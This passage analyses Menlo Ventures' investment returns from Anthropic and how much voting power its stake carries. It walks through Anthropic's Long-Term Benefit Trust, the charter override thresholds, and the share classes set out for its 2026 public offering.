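Anthropic has transformed Menlo's results. Renbarger obtained data showing that Menlo's recent funds had an internal rate of return (IRR) above 40%. The IRR is a yearly rate that depends on when money goes in and comes out, so faster gains produce a higher rate. An investment that doubles in one year has an IRR of 100%, while one that takes five years to double has an IRR of about 15%. Anthropic raised money at higher and higher prices within months, which pushes the IRR up sharply. The data ran only to the end of March 2026, before the Series H more than doubled Anthropic's valuation. But an IRR can be based on estimated values rather than cash that limited partners have received.

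In June 2026 Menlo announced $3 billion in new capital, the most it had ever raised and more than twice its 2023 total. Menlo Ventures XVII invests in seed and Series A rounds, and Inflection IV invests from Series B onward. The Next Web wrote that most funds are sold on a promise and this one "on a receipt", which was generous because Anthropic was still private and the $14 billion was an estimate. Anthropic may also not be the only reason Menlo raised so much. US funds of $500 million or more took 78% of the venture capital raised in the first three quarters of 2026, according to figures Terrats cites, so large funds in general were raising money successfully. Still, given its middling earlier returns, Menlo would have struggled to raise $3 billion without Anthropic.

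It is harder to say whether the new investors are paying for skill. One company accounts for so much of Menlo's record, which is no fault in a venture firm, but one success is weak evidence that another will follow. Suppose 200 firms each had a 1% chance of finding an investment this good by luck. On average, two would find one, and both would have a persuasive story about how they did it. Menlo's repeated purchases don't count as several successes, because they all depended on the same company doing well.

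The size of the bet is better evidence of skill than the choice of company. Many investors liked Anthropic in 2023, but Menlo made an unsolicited offer and wrote the largest check in its history when the outcome was very uncertain. CNBC reported that in April 2024 investors at Bessemer Venture Partners wrote a memo warning that a shortfall at Anthropic could wipe out part or all of their investment. Menlo had closed its deal two months earlier. But betting heavily also produces large losses, and nobody can tell from one case whether an investor has good judgment or just a large appetite for risk.

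Menlo's other AI investments are a better test. Renbarger reports that Lovable, Wispr and Suno, which Menlo backed in 2025, have risen sharply in value. Those are paper gains too, and Menlo may have won some of the deals because founders wanted a firm that had invested in Anthropic. The new funds also need far larger successes than the old ones did. To triple $3 billion, Menlo must get back $9 billion. If it owns 10% of its companies when it sells, they will have to be worth a combined $90 billion.

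## What say the stake gives Menlo in Anthropic

Menlo's shares probably carry between 1% and 2% of the votes on most questions put to Anthropic's shareholders. Seven founders control 50.1%, so they can outvote all the other shareholders combined. Menlo had little formal power before the public offering either, because Anthropic began limiting its investors' control in May 2023, in the funding round where Menlo first bought shares.

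### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

The directors of an ordinary company work mainly for its shareholders. Those of a public benefit corporation such as Anthropic must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company's conduct materially affects, and the company's stated purpose, according to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the November 2 version of its prospectus. Anthropic's charter defines that purpose as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly, so that humanity benefits over the long term.

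The law sets no weights for the three, so directors have wide discretion. They could turn down a lucrative contract on safety grounds, or sign it and argue that the revenue pays for safety research. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue over how directors balance the three, and at a listed company they need 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. Menlo easily qualifies, as does anyone else with $2 million of stock. Courts rarely second-guess directors who are well informed and have no conflict of interest.

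Shareholders of a public benefit corporation normally choose its directors. At Anthropic, they share that choice with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose five trustees have no financial stake in the company. The Trust holds Class T stock, which has no claim on profits but lets the trustees elect and remove part of the board. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that this part would grow over time to a majority. Anthropic created Class T when the Series C closed, so the stock has existed for as long as Menlo has owned shares. The trustees influence the company by choosing directors and giving advice. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes, citing the prospectus, that they have no authority over daily management or strategy.

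The Trust gained the right to elect two of five directors in July 2024 and three in November, according to *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, a 2024 post on the website AI Lab Watch. It was due to get that majority eight months after the board determined that Anthropic had raised $6 billion, or in May 2027 if that came sooner. Eight months before November was March 2024, the month after Menlo closed its round.

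Menlo's round almost certainly counted toward the $6 billion, and it may have taken Anthropic past that amount. A comment on the AI Lab Watch post lists $1.25 billion from the rounds and smaller investments up to August 2023, and $4 billion that Amazon had paid by the end of March 2024. Google's first $500 million brings the total to about $5.75 billion, and the $750 million from the Menlo-led round brings it to $6.5 billion. Promised money can't have counted, because Amazon's and Google's pledges would have taken Anthropic past $6 billion in 2023 and given the Trust its majority by the middle of 2024.

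This sum is an inference, and another $250 million from Google by March would have been enough to give the Trust its majority without Menlo. Google had promised far more than that, so Menlo's money probably brought the majority forward by months at most. Still, Menlo's investment helped give control of the board to people whom investors don't choose.

In November 2023, weeks before news of Menlo's round broke, the nonprofit board that controlled OpenAI fired Sam Altman. OpenAI's investors had no vote. Altman returned within days, after most of the staff threatened to leave and Microsoft, the largest investor, offered to hire them. Anyone buying Anthropic shares that winter had reason to ask whether its trustees could cause a similar crisis. The risk was not yet immediate, because the Trust had planned to elect its first director in September 2023 but did not announce one, Jay Kreps, until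 May 2024.

### Investors' power before the offering

Holders of preferred stock with voting rights together elected one director, Yasmin Razavi of Spark Capital. Menlo had no seat. By October 2026 the board had grown to seven seats, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post by loops (2026) on the forum LessWrong. Common shareholders elected Dario and Daniela Amodei, and the Trust was entitled to elect the other four.

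Razavi's seat carried more power than a single vote. Under earlier versions of the charter, certain decisions needed the approval of either the preferred shareholders' director or 61% of the board. On a five-member board, 61% means four directors, so the Trust's three directors could not make those decisions alone. A private agreement with investors listed the decisions, and outsiders don't know whether they included firing the chief executive.

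A vacancy made Razavi's vote more important in 2026. Kreps resigned in May and the Trust still hadn't replaced him in early October, which left a board of three Trust directors, Razavi and the two Amodeis. Dario Amodei, as chief executive, could break most ties, so if Razavi sided with the Amodeis, they could usually win even if all three Trust directors opposed them. Menlo benefited from this only indirectly. It shared Spark's interest in protecting preferred stock, but Razavi did not answer to Menlo and, like any director, owed a legal duty to the whole company.

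Investors also had a part in any attempt to override the Trust. The charter provided two ways for shareholders to approve a change to the Trust's powers, and both became harder in November 2025:

| Way to approve a change | Until November 2025 | From November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Three groups each agree | A majority of the founders' voting shares, of Series A preferred, and of other voting preferred | 75% of the founders' voting shares, 50% of Series A preferred, and 75% of other voting preferred |
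| One vote of all voting stock, leaving out Class T | 75% | 85% |

Changing the charter also required the votes of 75% of the board. Once the Trust had elected three of the five directors, at least two of those three would have had to agree to any change.

Menlo could not have forced a change under any of these rules, and it probably couldn't have blocked one alone. Until November 2025, investors needed half of the voting preferred stock outside the Series A to block a change made through the three-group route. *Anthropic Report* (2024), a summary by the data vendor Notice.co, lists about 312 million preferred shares outside the Series A. The whole $750 million round bought 25 million of these, or 8%. Some of the 312 million shares, including Amazon's and Google's, had no votes, but the 25 million would have made up at least half of the voting shares only if there were 50 million or fewer.

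From November 2025, more than a quarter of the group's votes was enough to block. Based on its present 1.6% stake, Menlo probably owned between 2% and 2.5% of Anthropic at that point, while the Series E and F investors owned about 12%. If all those newer shares had votes, Menlo held at most about a sixth of the group's votes, and less counting Spark and other early investors. Menlo would have had a veto only if a large part of the newer stock was non-voting. Even then, its opponents could have tried the other route, where blocking took more than 15% of all votes.

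The founders were in a much stronger position. They could block the first route outright, and they probably held more than 15% of all votes, enough to block the second. So investors could not have overridden the Trust unless the founders joined them.

This weakens a well-known criticism of the Trust. In *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, AI Lab Watch argued that stockholders could apparently overrule or abolish the Trust, so Anthropic had not shown that it could do anything they disliked. The later post on the charter gave the thresholds, which its author tentatively called "super reasonable". The criticism still applied to founders and investors acting together, and to the Trust's own agreement, which Anthropic had not published and which could have contained other ways to bypass the trustees.

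Anthropic has described the override as one of several "failsafe" provisions, with thresholds that rise as the Trust gains power. Its outside lawyers wrote in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) that the override "safeguards the interests of stockholders". That was reassuring for an investor worried about a repeat of what happened at OpenAI, though Menlo would have needed the founders' support to use the override.

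The Trust lost more power through delay than through any override. It appointed its first director eight months late, then left a seat empty during the year Anthropic prepared to go public.

### The new share classes

Anthropic rewrote its charter in September 2026. The preferred holders' director lost the special powers that earlier versions had provided, except for a trigger that protects investors against some kinds of dilution, although the private agreement with investors may have preserved others. The new charter had no provision for shareholders to override the Trust. Converting Class T into ordinary stock required the Trust's consent and a supermajority of several share classes. The LessWrong post concluded that any override must now be in the Trust's agreement, and predicted that Anthropic would amend the charter again at the offering.

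In August, two people familiar with the matter described a plan to give the founders extra votes, partly to insulate them from pressure from outside shareholders, according to The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*. By September, the company was asking shareholders to approve the plan, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*. Menlo was probably among those asked. It would have given up little by agreeing, since it had never had much control and the listing would finally let it sell its shares.

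The prospectus describes five classes of common stock:

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Share in profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders, financial investors | One per share, capped at 49.9% in total | Yes |
| N | Strategic partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires | Yes |
| T | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects a majority of the board | No |
| F | A company owned by seven founders | 50.1% of general votes | No |
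| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |

Class F is a single share. *Anthropic IPO Live* (Wise, 2026) reports that any four of the seven founders can decide how to vote it. New stock doesn't dilute it. The offering totaled 1.127 billion Class A shares at its close (Anthropic, 2026), nearly all of them new. The new shares reduced Menlo's percentage of the votes but left the founders' 50.1% unchanged.

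Preferred holders have also lost the right to elect a director. The Trust elects most of the board, and the founders' share normally decides the remaining seats. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that Class A holders generally can't affect the outcome of any vote "regardless of how they vote" (quoted in Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*).

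Menlo very probably holds Class A shares. Anthropic says Class N shares belong "primarily" to strategic business partners. Menlo could be an exception, but it invests for profit and doesn't sell Anthropic chips or cloud services.

Menlo's share of the vote depends on how many Class A shares exist. Anthropic has issued 13.4 billion shares of all kinds. Subtracting Amazon's and Google's 28.4% and the 847 million Class N shares that Anthropic put into its own Public Benefit Fund leaves an estimated 8.7 billion Class A shares. Menlo's 301 million shares are 3.4% of these, which gives it about 1.7% of the total vote, since Class A as a whole has 49.9%. Using the lower estimate of its stake, about 250 million shares, Menlo has 1.4%. This could be as low as 0.9% if there are more Class A shares than estimated. Menlo presumably casts these votes itself, including those for shares its special purpose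 vehicle bought with other people's money.

Each founder owns about 240 million Class A shares, no more than Menlo has, but four founders acting together control every general vote through Class F.

Menlo's votes could count for more in two situations. If no majority of the founders agrees on how to vote Class F, its votes are split in the same proportions as Class A's, which would double Menlo's weight to about 3.4%. With seven members and a yes-or-no question, a tie requires someone to abstain or leave. Class F also disappears once fewer than three of the seven have remained in the founders' company for 90 days. That could take decades, and Menlo will probably have sold its shares or passed them to its limited partners by then.

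In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the prospectus, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that the founders and employees together can now overrule the Trust. Menlo can't, alone or with other investors. In a crisis like OpenAI's, where staff had to threaten to resign to get Altman back, Anthropic's employees could use their formal vote alongside the founders.

### Influence without votes

An investor can also have influence because a company needs its money, contacts or goodwill. Menlo had some influence of this kind in early 2024, when $750 million was a large sum for Anthropic and Menlo was bringing it customers. Anthropic let Menlo set the timing of a round and use a structure that startups usually dislike, even though other shareholders complained.

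Menlo has mostly lost that leverage. It has invested about $1 billion, while Anthropic, according to Mowshowitz, had raised $141 billion before the offering and still had $131 billion of it. The offering raised another $91.6 billion. Given its current revenue, Anthropic also needs a venture firm's introductions much less. In 2025, Anthropic restricted special purpose vehicles, closing off the method Menlo had used to build its stake. This suggests that Menlo had little power over a decision that directly affected it.

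Menlo's closest continuing tie to Anthropic is the Anthology Fund, their joint program for young startups. Through it, Menlo deals regularly with Anthropic and sees what people build on Claude. Menlo could also use it to raise its startups' complaints about prices or access. But Menlo probably needs the partnership more than Anthropic does, because the Anthropic name helps Menlo win deals with founders and Anthropic could easily find another partner. If Anthropic launched a product that competed with one of the fund's companies, Menlo's 1% or 2% of the vote would not help it object.

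Mowshowitz estimates Anthropic's computing commitments at roughly $800 billion, several times its cash even after the offering. The company will have to earn or raise the difference, so it must care what customers, lenders and stock market investors think. Amazon and Google have no votes, but they supply much of the computing that Anthropic runs on, which would matter far more in a dispute than Menlo's Class A shares.

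Mowshowitz also argues that Anthropic wrote its prospectus to sound as much like a normal company as possible, and played down both the danger of AI and its willingness to make sacrifices for safety. This is one critic's judgment, and a prospectus is a poor guide to what a company would do in an emergency. If Mowshowitz is right, though, the wish to please investors affected what Anthropic told the public without any investor casting a vote.

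The share structure does little about this kind of pressure, because the people it puts in charge have money at stake too. At the offer price, each founder's Class A shares were worth about $20 billion. The founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which would still leave each of them with around $4 billion. They may well put safety ahead of profit when the two conflict, as Anthropic did when it refused the Pentagon's terms. But the trustees are the only people in the structure with no financial interest in the outcome, and founders and employees who own shares, as Menlo does, can overrule them.
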